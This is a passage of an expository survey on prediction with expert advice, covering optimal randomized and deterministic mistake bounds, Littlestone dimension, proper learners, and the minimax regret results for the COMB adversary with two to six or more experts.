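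For a fixed k and a very large number of experts, the binomial weights algorithm is within one mistake of the optimum. The proof uses a guessing game due to Stanisław Ulam. One player thinks of a number between 1 and n, and the other asks whether it belongs to various sets. The first player may lie up to k times. Each number corresponds to an expert, and each answer that would be a lie for that number corresponds to a mistake by that expert. The adversary in the prediction game divides the experts as the questioner divides the numbers, but the questioner wants to finish quickly and the adversary wants to go on as long as possible. The same strategy works for both, because Joel Spencer had shown that, when n is large enough, the questioner can always divide the numbers so that the total binomial weight halves exactly, whatever the answer. The other player then cannot shorten or lengthen the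 game. The number of experts this proof needs is on the order of 2 to the power 2^k, which for k = 10 has more than 300 digits.

In the running example, the deterministic optimum lies somewhere between 24 and 29.

### Can a randomized learner achieve half of D?

The rounding argument shows that a randomized learner can at best halve the deterministic optimum. Vovk's bound is exactly half the weighted majority bound, which suggests that binomial weights might have a randomized counterpart with a guarantee of D/2, perhaps plus a constant. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tried to construct one but failed, and left the question open.

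Jacob Abernethy, John Langford and Manfred Warmuth gave a partial answer in 2006, in *Continuous Experts and the Binning Algorithm*. They showed that for every k, if there are enough experts, the best randomized guarantee is at most D/2 plus a constant that doesn't depend on k, where D is the deterministic optimum. Filmus and colleagues later gave a more concrete condition on the number of experts n. If k is at most c log₂ n for some fixed c < 1/2, the best randomized guarantee is at most D/2 plus a constant that depends on c. For k = 10, this requires more than 4¹⁰ experts, or about a million.

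The final version of the same paper settles the question for every n and k. Let M(n, k) be the best guarantee of a randomized learner. Filmus and colleagues prove that, for all n ≥ 2, M(n, k) exceeds D(n, k)/2 by at most a constant times √D(n, k). With two experts the excess grows in proportion to √D(n, k), so a constant cannot replace the √D(n, k) term, and the general answer to the question is no. The leading factor of one half already followed from Vovk's results, and Filmus and colleagues note that the conference version mistakenly presented it as new.

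### Trees of questions

The proof describes each strategy of the adversary as a tree. It builds on a 1988 result by Nick Littlestone about a more general game, in which a hypothesis class replaces the experts. A hypothesis class is a set of rules that each give a yes-or-no answer to every question in some domain. In each round the adversary poses a question, the learner guesses, and the adversary reveals the answer. In the basic version, at least one hypothesis must agree with all the answers.

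A tree of questions starts with one question at the root, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf. The class *shatters* the tree if, for every branch, some hypothesis gives all the answers along it. The Littlestone dimension d of the class is the greatest depth of a shattered tree whose branches all have the same length.

Take hypotheses 0, 1, 2 and 3 about the points 1, 2 and 3, where hypothesis i assigns yes to every point up to i and no to the rest. The adversary can ask about point 2 first, then about point 1 if the answer was no or point 3 if it was yes. Each of the four possible pairs of answers fits some hypothesis, so the dimension is at least 2. It is less than 3 because a tree of depth 3 has eight branches, each requiring a different hypothesis, and there are only four hypotheses.

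Against a deterministic learner, the adversary can follow a path down a shattered tree of depth d and contradict every guess, forcing d mistakes. Littlestone showed that the learner can make at most d mistakes. For each of the two possible answers, it computes the dimension of the set of hypotheses that would remain, and it guesses the answer with the higher dimension. The two sets cannot both have dimension d, because their trees could then be joined under the current question to make a shattered tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

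Prediction with expert advice is a special case in which the question in each round is the list of recommendations, and hypothesis i is that expert i is right. The adversary can pose any list, which makes this the hardest class with n hypotheses. To allow for k mistakes, we require only that for each branch, some expert disagrees with it in at most k places. The deterministic optimum is then the greatest depth of such a tree, again with all branches equally long.

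### A coin-tossing adversary and the learner that matches it

Against a randomized learner, the adversary walks down the tree by tossing a fair coin for each answer. This costs the learner 1/2 per round on average whatever p is, so its expected total is half the expected length of a branch, where a branch of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The *randomized Littlestone dimension* is half the largest expected branch length that the adversary can achieve with a shattered tree. (If longer and longer trees keep raising it slightly, we take the limit.)

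The branches no longer have to be equally long. With three experts, one of them perfect, the best tree has one branch of length 1 and two of length 2. The length of the shortest branch, 1, is the deterministic optimum. The expected branch length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5, and half of that, 0.75, is the randomized value.

Filmus and colleagues prove that the learner can always hold its expected mistakes down to this dimension. Write R₀ for the randomized dimension that would remain after the answer 0, and R₁ for the one after 1. The learner announces

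p = (1 + R₁ − R₀)/2,

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. As in the recursion for a perfect expert, this p makes the current loss plus the dimension that remains equal to (1 + R₀ + R₁)/2 under both answers. The current dimension is never smaller than that, because the adversary could pose this very question and continue with the best tree on either side. The learner must now also keep track of how many mistakes each expert has left.

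Suppose two experts, A and B, may each make one mistake. If only one expert is left and may still make one mistake, the value is 1, since the learner copies that expert and loses 1 when the expert errs. The other values can then be worked out in turn.

| Mistakes A and B may still make | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | ½ (1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | ½ (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.25 |
| 1 and 1 | ½ (1 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 1.75 |

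In the first disagreement the learner announces 1/2 and loses 1/2. If B is wrong, the learner sides with A with probability 3/4 the next time they disagree. If A is right that time, the learner loses 1/4, B drops out, and A's one remaining mistake adds another 1 to the loss. If A is wrong, the learner loses 3/4 then and 1/2 in the last disagreement. The total loss is 1.75 in both cases.

### Two experts, exactly

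For two experts and any k, Filmus and colleagues give the exact value:

M(2, k) = k + (k + ½) C(2k, k)/4^k.

Their proof first shows that rounds in which both experts agree do not help the adversary, so it can let A always say 0 and B always say 1. The adversary then chooses outcomes by coin toss for 2k + 1 rounds, and the learner makes k + ½ mistakes on average. The two experts' mistakes add up to 2k + 1, so one of them has made more than k and is ruled out. The other has made some smaller number j, and the adversary can force the learner to make k − j more mistakes. On average j is k + ½ minus half the gap between the two experts' mistake counts. The learner's expected total is therefore k plus half the average gap after 2k + 1 coin tosses, which gives the formula.

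With k = 1 there are three tosses. The gap is 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, so it averages 1.5, and the value is again 1.75. A deterministic learner may have to make 2k + 1 = 3 mistakes.

| k | Deterministic optimum, D(2, k) | Half of it | M(2, k) | Excess over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 21 | 10.5 | 11.85 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 201 | 100.5 | 105.66 | 5.16 |
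| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,000.5 | 1,017.85 | 17.35 |

The average gap grows like the square root of the number of tosses, and for large k the excess is close to √(k/π), which is the √D term that cannot be removed.

The formula also raises the lower bound for the running example from 12 to 13.35. The adversary plays the same three opening rounds as before, which add 1.5 to the learner's total, and then the two-expert game with k = 10, which adds 11.85.

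Randomizing may help much less if the two experts have different limits. Filmus and colleagues extend the formula to this case. With limits of ten and one, the randomized optimum is about 10.004 and the deterministic optimum is 12. The adversary does best by using up the first expert's ten mistakes, and randomizing does not protect the learner from those.

### Why the optimum stays close to half of D

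With more than two experts, nobody has a simple description of the optimal tree, so the general proof has to work without one. It uses the fact that most branches of an optimal tree have similar lengths.

In an optimal tree, the expected numbers of remaining rounds after the two answers to a question differ by at most 2. If they differed by more, the adversary could make the walk longer on average by skipping the question and going straight to the longer continuation. Asking the question adds one round, but the equal chance of getting the shorter continuation lowers the expected length by more than one round. Each coin toss therefore moves the expected final length up or down by at most 1.

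A sum of many such small random changes rarely strays far from its average. Filmus and colleagues use a standard inequality of this type to show that if the average branch length is E, the probability that a branch is shorter than (1 − ε)E is at most e^(−ε²E/4). When the average is 10,000 rounds, fewer than one walk in 500 ends before round 9,500. This need not hold for trees in general. For example, an infinite path that occasionally opens into a very deep complete tree can have a finite average length and an infinite variance.

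A counting argument relates the average branch length to D. If t answers are coin tosses, a given expert makes at most k mistakes with probability S(t, k)/2^t, so the probability that at least one of n experts makes at most k mistakes is at most n × S(t, k)/2^t. This bound is at least 1 when t = D and below 1 for larger t. If the average branch were much longer than D, almost all random walks would still be inside the tree well after round D, so almost all strings of answers would leave some expert with at most k mistakes. The bound rules this out once t exceeds D by a large multiple of √D. The expected branch length is therefore at most D plus a term of order √D, and halving it gives the theorem.

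The same count bounds M(16, 10) in the running example. If we cap each of these probabilities at 1 and sum over all t from 1 onwards, the first 29 terms contribute 29 and the rest about 2.6. So under pure coin-tossing, some expert stays within ten mistakes for at most 31.6 rounds on average. At least one of those rounds, on average, comes after the walk has left the tree, because the expert who fits the branch is expected to agree with a fair coin for one more round. The expected branch length is therefore at most 30.6, and M(16, 10) is at most half that, 15.3.

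| Running example | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic optimum | 24 | 29 |
| Randomized optimum | 13.35 | 15.3 |

For 16 experts and k = 1, this calculation gives 3.625 expected mistakes, and the adversary can force that many. It uses the Hamming code for the experts' advice and tosses coins to choose the answers for seven rounds, which causes 3.5 expected mistakes. With probability 1/8, the answers match one expert's advice exactly. That expert can still make a mistake, so the adversary can force one more from the learner. This adds 0.125 to the expected total, so the randomized optimum is exactly 3.625.

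### Any hypothesis class

The number of experts is a poor measure of difficulty when the pool has structure. For example, the class of singletons over an infinite set of points contains infinitely many hypotheses, each of which labels one point yes and all the others no. Every bound that contains ln n is therefore useless. But a learner that predicts no until the first yes makes at most one mistake, and the Littlestone dimension of the class is 1.

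Filmus and colleagues prove that for any class of at least two hypotheses with dimension d, where the best hypothesis makes at most k mistakes, the optimal expected number of mistakes is

k + a term of order (√(kd) + d).

For n experts, the dimension d is log₂ n rounded down, and the formula agrees with the known regret of order √(k ln n) + ln n. The proof of the upper bound uses a 2021 result by Noga Alon and colleagues, which limits the regret over T rounds to order √(Td). The adversary needs only about a constant times M rounds to force nearly all of the M expected mistakes, so M ≤ k + a constant times √(Md). Solving for M gives the formula.

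For the lower bound, when k is at most d, an older argument by Littlestone and Warmuth shows that the adversary can force k + d/2 mistakes. When k is larger, the adversary first plays k rounds that cause a regret of order √(kd). It then makes the best hypothesis use up its remaining mistakes, and the learner makes at least as many in those rounds.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed how to make any deterministic learner tolerate wrong answers by running many simulated copies of it. When a copy disagrees with the answer, either the answer was corrupted or the copy made a mistake, so the method keeps a version for each possibility. For a class of dimension d with k corrupted answers, it makes at most about 4.4(k + d) mistakes. Peter Auer and Philip Long later brought the coefficient of k arbitrarily close to 2, but increased the coefficient of d. The work of Filmus and colleagues implies a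 bound of 2k plus terms of order √(kd) and d, and no deterministic learner can improve on the coefficient 2.

### Short games and unknown k

How much does a limit on the number of rounds help the learner? Write M for the optimum without a limit. Filmus and colleagues prove the following for a game of T rounds:

- If T is at most M, the value is exactly T/2, and advice is no help in the worst case.
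- If T is between M and 2M, the value is at most T/2, and falls short of it by at most √(8T ln T) + 1.
- If T is more than 2M, the value is at most M, and falls short of it by at most √(8M ln M) + 1.

These allowances are small only when M is large. With M = 10,000 the shortfall is at most about 9 per cent, but with M = 15 the formula's bound on the shortfall is larger than M. In the running example the adversary has a complete tree of depth 24, so the value is exactly T/2 for every T up to 24.

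Sometimes the adversary can approach M but never reach it. With a single expert who may err once, the value over T rounds is 1 − 2^(−T), because the coin agrees with the expert in every round with probability 2^(−T).

When k is unknown, a learner can run the optimal learner for every possible k and treat each one as an expert. Filmus and colleagues combine these learners with Squint, an algorithm by Wouter Koolen and Tim van Erven, and give the learner for k a starting weight of 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). If the best expert makes k mistakes, the combined learner's expected number of mistakes is at most M plus a term of order √(M log((k + 1) log M)).

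The extra term is negligible compared with M, but it can be large compared with the regret. When k is much larger than n, the term exceeds √(k ln n), and the adjusted weights of Yaroshinsky and colleagues give a better guarantee. It is an open question how few extra mistakes an algorithm can make when it doesn't know k.

### Proper learners in general classes

In a general class, a proper learner must draw one of the hypotheses at random before it receives the question. With n experts, one of them perfect, this restriction increases the expected number of mistakes by at most 39 per cent. In other classes the increase can grow without limit.

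In *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, Chase and Mehalel (2026) study the case where some hypothesis is always right. They prove that a proper learner can keep its expected mistakes to order d log T over T rounds, and that for some classes no proper learner can do better. The best earlier upper bound had log⁶ T in place of log T. An unrestricted learner can make at most d mistakes, however long the game lasts.

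The singletons show where the logarithm comes from. Suppose there are 100,000 points and 1.4 million rounds, and the adversary answers no every time. An unrestricted learner can always predict no and make no mistakes. A proper learner has to choose a hypothesis that predicts yes for at least one point, and the adversary asks about the points that carry the most weight.

- If the learner spreads its weight evenly over all 100,000 hypotheses throughout, it loses 1/100,000 per round, or 14 in total.
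- If it drops each refuted hypothesis, the adversary refutes them one at a time, as it did with experts, and the losses add up to about 11.1.

Chase and Mehalel prove that mixing the two strategies does not avoid the logarithm either.

For the upper bound, their learner tries to imitate Littlestone's deterministic one. It looks for a distribution over the remaining hypotheses that, on every question, agrees with Littlestone's guess with high probability. They show that if no such distribution exists, a fairly small number of subclasses, each of lower dimension, cover the remaining hypotheses. Any of these subclasses could contain the right hypothesis, so the learner runs a copy of the method on each and combines the copies with Hedge. Each split lowers the dimension, so the splitting ends after at most d steps.

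### Intervals

For most classes, researchers know the Littlestone dimension only up to constant factors. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, computed it exactly for the intervals on a line of m points. A hypothesis in this class says yes to the points of one interval, which may be empty, and no to the rest. The dimension is the largest d for which the d-th number of the following sequence, counting from zero, is at most m + 1:

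1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 56, 80, ...

Starting with the fifth number after the 1, each number is twice the one two places before it. Doubling m + 1 therefore adds exactly two mistakes, one for each end of the interval. With 100 points the dimension is 11, while the halving algorithm guarantees at most 12 mistakes, a bound that depends only on the number of intervals.

The natural method is to predict no until the first yes, then run a binary search for each end of the interval. Binary search is optimal when there is only one boundary to find, but this method is not always optimal for intervals. With seven points, the adversary can force it to make five mistakes, while the optimum is four. Daga and Ramu find that the method can make one more mistake than the optimum for 50,847 of the line lengths below 100,000, and never more than one. They also give exact formulas for unions of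 several intervals, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean.

The randomized dimension is harder to determine. They compute it exactly for rules with one boundary, such as the four hypotheses about three points above. They also describe a simple adversary for intervals and prove that the loss it forces is within 0.64 of the optimum. They conjecture that this adversary is optimal and have confirmed it for up to 70 points.

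### What is not known exactly

With three or more experts, there is no general formula for M(n, k) or its deterministic counterpart. Filmus and colleagues ask whether the randomized optimum is always within order √M_D of M_D/2, where M_D is the deterministic optimum. Their theorem uses D instead of M_D, and D can exceed M_D, as the case of three experts shows.

A program can compute individual values by applying the recursion for p to every possible position, since the adversary's position depends only on how many experts have made each number of mistakes. Filmus and colleagues estimate the running time at order n^(2k), and ask whether some method runs in time polynomial in n and k. The running example has about 13 million positions, which an ordinary computer can handle.

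In 2008, Abernethy, Warmuth and Joel Yellin found an optimal algorithm for proper learners by analysing random walks. The optimal number of mistakes for these learners has a simple closed form when one expert is perfect, but Filmus and colleagues list the general case as an open question.

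## The least regret possible over a fixed number of rounds

Now suppose that the best expert may make any number of mistakes, but both sides know that the game ends after T rounds. In 1997 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a formula for the smallest regret a learner can guarantee, and showed how it grows when n and T are both large. The exact growth rates for small, fixed numbers of experts took decades to work out. Cover solved the case of two experts in the 1960s, but the case of five was not solved until 2026.

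### Working backwards from the last round

Against fair coin tosses every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, so an adversary that tosses coins can only raise the regret by choosing advice that makes one of the experts look good. Let M be the list of the experts' mistake counts so far, and let v(M, r) be the average number of mistakes the best expert will have at the end, if r coin-toss rounds remain and the adversary chooses the advice to make this number as small as possible. Then

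v(M, 0) = the smallest count in M,

v(M, r) = the smallest value of ½ (v₀ + v₁) over all possible advice,

where v₀ is the value with r − 1 rounds left if the answer is 0, and v₁ is the value if it is 1. From a level start this adversary forces a regret of T/2 − v(0, T).

The learner can hold the regret to exactly that amount by announcing

p = (1 + v₀ − v₁)/2.

As in the recursion for a perfect expert, this p makes the two answers equally good for the adversary. With either answer, the learner's loss minus the best expert's expected total is (1 − v₀ − v₁)/2, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the answer in some way other than a coin flip. The formula always gives a p between 0 and 1, because a single answer changes each expert's count by at most one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that the adversary does just as well when its experts give only yes-or-no advice.

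The formula is simplest when each expert writes down all its advice before the game and the learner may read it. Let R be the number of mistakes the best expert makes, averaged over all 2^T possible strings of answers. The smallest possible regret against these experts is T/2 − R.

If 16 experts give the 16 strings of the Hamming code from the previous section as their advice over seven rounds, and coin tosses decide the outcomes, the best expert makes no mistakes with probability 1/8 and one mistake otherwise. So R is 7/8 and the regret is 3.5 − 0.875 = 2.625. No adversary can do better with 16 experts in seven rounds, because each expert has a perfect record under coin tosses with probability 1/128, so the chance that at least one of the 16 does is at most 1/8.

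An adversary can sometimes force more regret by adapting the advice to the answers so far than by fixing it in advance. With three experts and four rounds, fixed advice forces a regret of 1, while adaptive advice can force 17/16. In an earlier version of their paper, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues applied the formula T/2 − R to all experts whose advice a learner can compute from the past answers, but they later withdrew the claim. If future advice depends on the current answer, v₀ and v₁ can differ by more than 1, which puts the p in the formula outside the permitted range.

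Computing v takes time exponential in n, but when the advice is fixed in advance, the learner can estimate v₀ and v₁ by sampling. It chooses the remaining answers by coin toss, counts how many mistakes the best expert would make, and averages this count over many repetitions.

### Many experts and many rounds

When n and T are both large, the smallest possible regret is close to

√((T ln n)/2).

The lower bound comes from the experts in the discussion of mixable losses, who toss a coin for every piece of advice. The luckiest of them makes about √((T ln n)/2) fewer mistakes than the learner.

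For the upper bound, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use their algorithm P, the family of Vovk-type rules described earlier. It guarantees a regret of at most

√((T ln(n + 1))/2) + ½ log₂ (n + 1).

A learner that knows a limit k on the best expert's mistakes can keep its regret below √(k ln n) + ½ log₂ n. If it knows the number of rounds T instead, it can add an imaginary expert who always contradicts the first expert. One of these two is right in each round, so one of them makes at most T/2 mistakes over the game. Setting k = T/2 and replacing n by n + 1 then bounds the regret by √((T ln(n + 1))/2) + ½ log₂(n + 1). Hedge, when tuned to T, achieves √((T ln n)/2) without the additional logarithm.

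With 16 experts and 100 rounds, Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 11.8. An adversary that gives the experts independent random advice forces a regret of about 8.8. If it splits them at random into two opposing groups of eight each round, it forces about 9.1, because the experts can then never all be right or all be wrong in the same round. The least possible regret for this game therefore lies between about 9.1 and 11.8. The gap closes slowly as the number of experts grows. The luckiest of 16 random experts reaches only 75 per cent of the value given by the limiting formula, and the luckiest of a million reaches about 93 per cent.

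A guarantee in terms of T does not depend on how good the best expert is. If the best of the 16 experts makes ten mistakes in 100 rounds, Hedge tuned to T makes at most 21.8 expected mistakes, while a learner that knows k = 10 can guarantee at most 15.3. Tuning to T is useful when the best expert is only slightly better than random guessing.

### Two experts and a random walk

Cover's adversary has one expert, A, say 1 in every round and the other, B, say 0, and it tosses a fair coin for each answer. A's lead over B then rises or falls by one in each round, so it performs a simple random walk. The two experts make T mistakes between them. If the final gap is g, the better one makes (T − g)/2, which is g/2 fewer than the learner's average of T/2. The regret is therefore half the average distance of a random walk from its starting point after T steps. That distance is close to √(2T/π), so the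 regret is close to

√(T/(2π)), or about 0.399 √T.

With two experts, the least possible regret over 100 rounds is 3.98. Hedge's guarantee over T rounds is √((T ln 2)/2), which is 5.89 for T = 100, 48 per cent more than the least possible.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, describe the learner's best play. When the two experts disagree, the learner follows each with the probability that this expert would finish ahead if coin tosses decided all the remaining rounds, including the present one. A tie goes to the expert who was ahead just before the last round.

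Suppose A leads by one with three rounds left. There are eight equally likely sequences of tosses:

- In four of them A finishes ahead outright.
- In two more the experts finish level, but A was ahead before the last round.
- In the other two B wins.

The learner follows A with probability 3/4. The recursion gives the same number, since the probability of winning equals (1 + v₀ − v₁)/2.

Gravin and colleagues call this probability matching. They prove that it is the only optimal rule for two experts, and that no multiplicative weights algorithm or mixture of them reproduces it. The two kinds of rule differ near the end of a game. Suppose A leads by ten in a game of 100 rounds. Probability matching follows A with probability 0.92 if 50 rounds remain, and with certainty if ten remain, because B can then at best draw level. Hedge with a learning rate tuned to 100 rounds follows A with probability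 0.91 in both cases.

Gravin and colleagues mostly study a game that stops after each round with a fixed probability δ, so it lasts about 1/δ rounds on average. Nobody can tell how many rounds remain, and with two experts the best rule depends only on the lead d of one over the other. The learner follows the trailing expert with probability ½ ξ^d, where ξ is slightly below 1 (about 0.87 for δ = 1/100). They also solved the game for three experts, where probability matching is again optimal. If one expert leads the other two by five and δ is 1/100, the learner follows the leader with probability 0.67 and each of the others with probability 0.16.

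### Choosing an expert and guessing the answer

In most of this later work, the learner doesn't see any advice. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) defines a version in which the learner is proper, like Hedge. As in the game with a perfect expert, having to choose an expert can put the learner at a real disadvantage. With three experts and a single round, an adversary that picks one expert at random to be right forces a regret of 2/3 on a proper learner, compared with only 1/2 in the guessing game.

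The handicap disappears against an adversary that divides the experts into two camps in every round and tosses a fair coin to decide which camp is right. A learner that chooses an expert is right half the time, whichever expert it chooses. In the guessing game, the same adversary has one camp say 1 and the other say 0, and tosses the coin to decide the answer. The learner hears the advice before it guesses, but it still errs half the time. The experts' records develop in the same way in both games, so the regret is the same.

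A learner in the guessing game can also copy any learner that chooses experts, by setting p to the total probability on the experts who say 1. The optimal regret in the guessing game is therefore never larger than in the choosing game. The two are equal whenever the adversary's best strategy in the choosing game is to split the experts into two camps and let a fair coin decide which camp is right. In long games with a fixed number of experts, they differ by an amount that is small compared with √T, as the equation below shows.

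### Why the adversary wants ties

Gravin and colleagues show that an optimal adversary can give all experts the same chance of being right in each round, whatever has happened before. Every learner does equally well against such an adversary, so the regret depends only on how far the best expert finishes ahead of the average. The adversary's task is therefore to make that lead as large as possible. Reacting to the learner's earlier choices does not help the adversary, as the next section explains.

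Consider one round with two camps and a fair coin. If a single expert leads, that expert is right with probability 1/2 and so is the learner, and the expected regret does not change. But if two experts share the lead and stand in opposite camps, one of them is certain to be right. The best record improves by a full point while the learner expects half a point, and the regret grows by 1/2. Over the whole game,

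expected regret = ½ × the expected number of rounds that begin with a tie for the lead between opposed experts.

With two experts and 100 rounds, the random walk is at zero at the start of 7.96 rounds on average, which again gives a regret of 3.98. With more experts, the adversary has to arrange the camps so that another expert ties with the leader as often as possible. In the game with three experts and four rounds, adaptive advice beats fixed advice because the adversary can regroup the experts according to their records, which raises the expected number of such ties from 2 to 2⅛.

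Gravin and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this, called COMB. Before every round, the adversary ranks the experts by their records, puts the odd ranks in one group and the even ranks in the other, and tosses a fair coin to choose between the groups. Neighbours in the ranking are always in opposite groups, so every gap between them changes in every round. In particular, whenever the leader and the runner-up are tied, the next round puts one of them ahead.

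They proved that COMB is optimal for three experts in the game with random stopping, up to terms that become negligible as δ goes to zero. Setting the leader against the other two does equally well. For four experts, they calculated the regret that COMB causes and found that the computed optimum approached the same value. The exactly optimal adversary's best move with four experts depends on the size of the gaps and on δ, as well as on the ranking. They nevertheless conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for every number of experts, meaning that the ratio of its regret to the optimal regret approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

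Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020), in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*, proved the conjecture for four experts under random stopping, and a companion paper from the same year solved the game with a fixed number of rounds. For five experts, Chase (2019) had already found strong computational evidence that COMB is not asymptotically optimal. His paper, *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, compared COMB, which sets ranks 1, 3 and 5 against 2 and 4, with a strategy that sets only ranks 1 and 3 against the rest. Jeff Calder, Nadejda Drenska and Drisana Mosaphir later computed approximate solutions for up to ten experts, which also suggested that setting ranks 1 and 3 against the rest is best when there are five.

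### An equation for long games

To settle the matter, researchers used a method that Drenska and Robert Kohn had introduced. It replaces the round-by-round recursion with a differential equation that describes very long games.

Let xᵢ be the learner's regret against expert i so far, divided by √T, and let τ be the fraction of the rounds still to come. Let U(τ, x) be the regret at the end of the game under best play, also divided by √T. With no time left it is simply the largest xᵢ. Before that it satisfies

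∂U/∂τ = ½ × the maximum over v of vᵀ(∇²U)v.

Here v assigns each expert to one of the two camps with a 0 or 1. The expression vᵀ(∇²U)v is the curvature of U in the direction v, or its second derivative when the regrets against all experts marked 1 rise together.

Curvature appears because the adversary tosses a fair coin. If U were linear in the direction of the toss, gains and losses would cancel on average. Where U curves upward, a step in one direction adds more than a step in the other takes away, so the adversary gains in proportion to the curvature. It therefore divides the experts into the two camps that make the curvature largest. Mixing several divisions at random would give it only the average of their curvatures, which can't exceed the largest, so two camps and a fair coin are enough. The learner does best by following expert i with probability ∂U/∂xᵢ, which cancels the linear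 part of U.

This is the heat equation, except that an opponent chooses the direction in which the heat spreads at every point. With two experts only one direction matters, so it becomes the ordinary heat equation, whose solution gives Cover's 1/√(2π). Drenska and Kohn proved that when the experts start level, the minimax regret of the actual game divided by √T converges to U(1, 0) as T grows.

The equation also gives a short proof of the general upper bound, which appears in Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*. For any learning rate η, consider the function

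(1/η) ln(e^(ηx₁) + ... + e^(ηxₙ)) + ητ/8.

At τ = 0, this function is at least the largest xᵢ. Its curvature in any direction v is at most η/4, so it grows with τ at least as fast as the equation requires and stays above U. At the start of the game, with the experts level, its value is (ln n)/η + η/8. Choosing η = √(8 ln n) minimizes this value, giving √((ln n)/2).

For up to five experts, mathematicians have solved the equation exactly:

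| Experts | Best camp, by rank | Optimal regret divided by √T | As a formula | √((ln n)/2) | Excess of the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.399 | 1/√(2π) | 0.589 | 48% |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.532 | √(8/(9π)) | 0.741 | 39% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 0.627 | √(π/8) | 0.833 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | 0.692 | 45π^(3/2)/(256√2) | 0.897 | 30% |

These constants also apply to the guessing game. With five experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learner has a regret of about 69, while Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 90.

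### Five experts

In September 2026, Calder and Drenska solved the five-expert version of the equation for games with random stopping. Later that month, they derived the solution for a fixed number of rounds in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026). In both versions, setting ranks 1 and 3 against ranks 2, 4 and 5 is optimal in every position. COMB, which sets ranks 1, 3 and 5 against ranks 2 and 4, is optimal only when the top two experts are level and the third and fourth are also level. In all other positions, its curvature is strictly smaller.

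To prove this, the two mathematicians had to show that none of the sixteen ways of dividing five experts into two camps ever beats putting the experts ranked 1 and 3 in one camp and the other three in the other. For a fixed number of rounds, they reduced the problem to finding the signs of 41 infinite series in one variable, and a computer established those signs using exact bounds. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorems, and the mathematicians say that ChatGPT and Claude helped develop the proofs.

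Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026) independently reached the same solution in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*. They model the gaps between the experts as a randomly moving particle that bounces off walls whenever two experts tie. They use this model to find the formula, then prove the sixteen comparisons by hand, without computer certificates.

The two versions of the equation are closely related. A game with a small stopping probability δ has a random length, and regret grows with the square root of the length. If one way of forming the camps is best for games of every length, the regret under random stopping is the constant from the table times the average of √(length), which is √π/2 (about 0.886) times √(1/δ). With five experts and δ = 1/10,000, the regret is about 61, compared with 69 in a game of exactly 10,000 rounds. Gravin and colleagues conjectured that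 the ratio between these two regrets is √π/2 for every number of experts. Mathematicians have proved this for up to five experts, and Calder and Drenska show that it also holds in the limit of many experts, but the conjecture remains open for any particular number above five.

These results do not quite refute the original conjecture about COMB. The conjecture concerns the actual game when all experts start level, and a level start is one of the few positions in which COMB is optimal for the equation. The results do imply that, with best play on both sides, the regret in that game divided by √T converges to 0.692. To show that COMB achieves less, one must also follow the positions it leads to and prove that the small losses there add up to an amount proportional to √T.

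COMB moves every gap in every round, so it is hard to see how the experts could stay in the favourable positions. Chase's computations compared the two strategies in the actual game. Calder and Drenska have announced a proof that COMB fails for five or more experts when all experts start level. They listed the companion paper as in preparation in November 2026, and it does not appear to have come out since.

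### Six or more experts

For six or more experts, no fixed division by rank is optimal in every position. Calder and Drenska prove this for the equation, both with random stopping and with a fixed number of rounds. They eliminate the candidates in three steps:

1. When the lower-ranked experts are very far behind, they have almost no influence on the regret. A division that is optimal for n experts must therefore also be optimal for the top five alone. Since ranks 1 and 3 against the rest is the only such division for five experts, every candidate must treat the top five in this way.
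2. When one expert is far ahead, an optimal division can put at most one other expert in the leader's camp. The third expert already occupies that place, so all experts from the sixth down must join the opposite camp. This leaves one candidate, ranks 1 and 3 against everyone else.
3. When three experts lead by the same margin and all the others are level behind them, the optimality of this last candidate would require U to have more curvature than the equation allows.

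The result still holds if the adversary draws a division at random with fixed probabilities in every round. With a fixed number of rounds, it also holds if the division depends on how much time is left. The best division must depend on the sizes of the gaps, and nobody has described it. The theorem doesn't cover the level start. Some fixed division might still achieve the best constant there, although the title of the announced companion paper says that none does for six or more experts.

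COMB is still a strong adversary. Vladimir Kobzar, Kohn and Zhilei Wang showed that in long games with a fixed number of rounds, it does at least as well as an adversary that randomizes completely. Random advice forces a regret close to √((T ln n)/2) when the number of experts n is large, so the proportion by which COMB can fall short of the optimum shrinks to zero as n grows.

For large pools of experts, the learner does not need to know T. Calder and Drenska cite a recent algorithm by Cai and colleagues whose regret after t rounds is, for every t, at most √((t ln n)/2) times a factor slightly above 1. This factor approaches 1 as n grows, but only at a rate of about √((ln ln n)/(ln n)).

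## What the adversary may know, and whether randomness helps

A randomized learner's guarantee depends on how much the adversary knows about the coin. We can distinguish three adversaries:

- An *oblivious* adversary fixes all the advice and answers before the game. Because p depends only on the advice and past answers, it can work out every p in advance.
- An *adaptive* adversary also sees each guess after the learner makes it, and can choose later advice and answers accordingly.
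- A *coin-reading* adversary sees the current guess before it answers.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider an oblivious adversary realistic for weather forecasting, because the forecast does not affect the rain. Opponents in a game, or other traders in a stock market, may react to what the learner did earlier, so an adaptive adversary models them better. A coin-reading adversary would need access to the learner's random numbers.

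The learner's total loss, the sum of |y − p|, stays within its bound against all three adversaries, because the bound holds for every sequence of advice and answers. The cases differ in how this loss relates to the number of wrong guesses.

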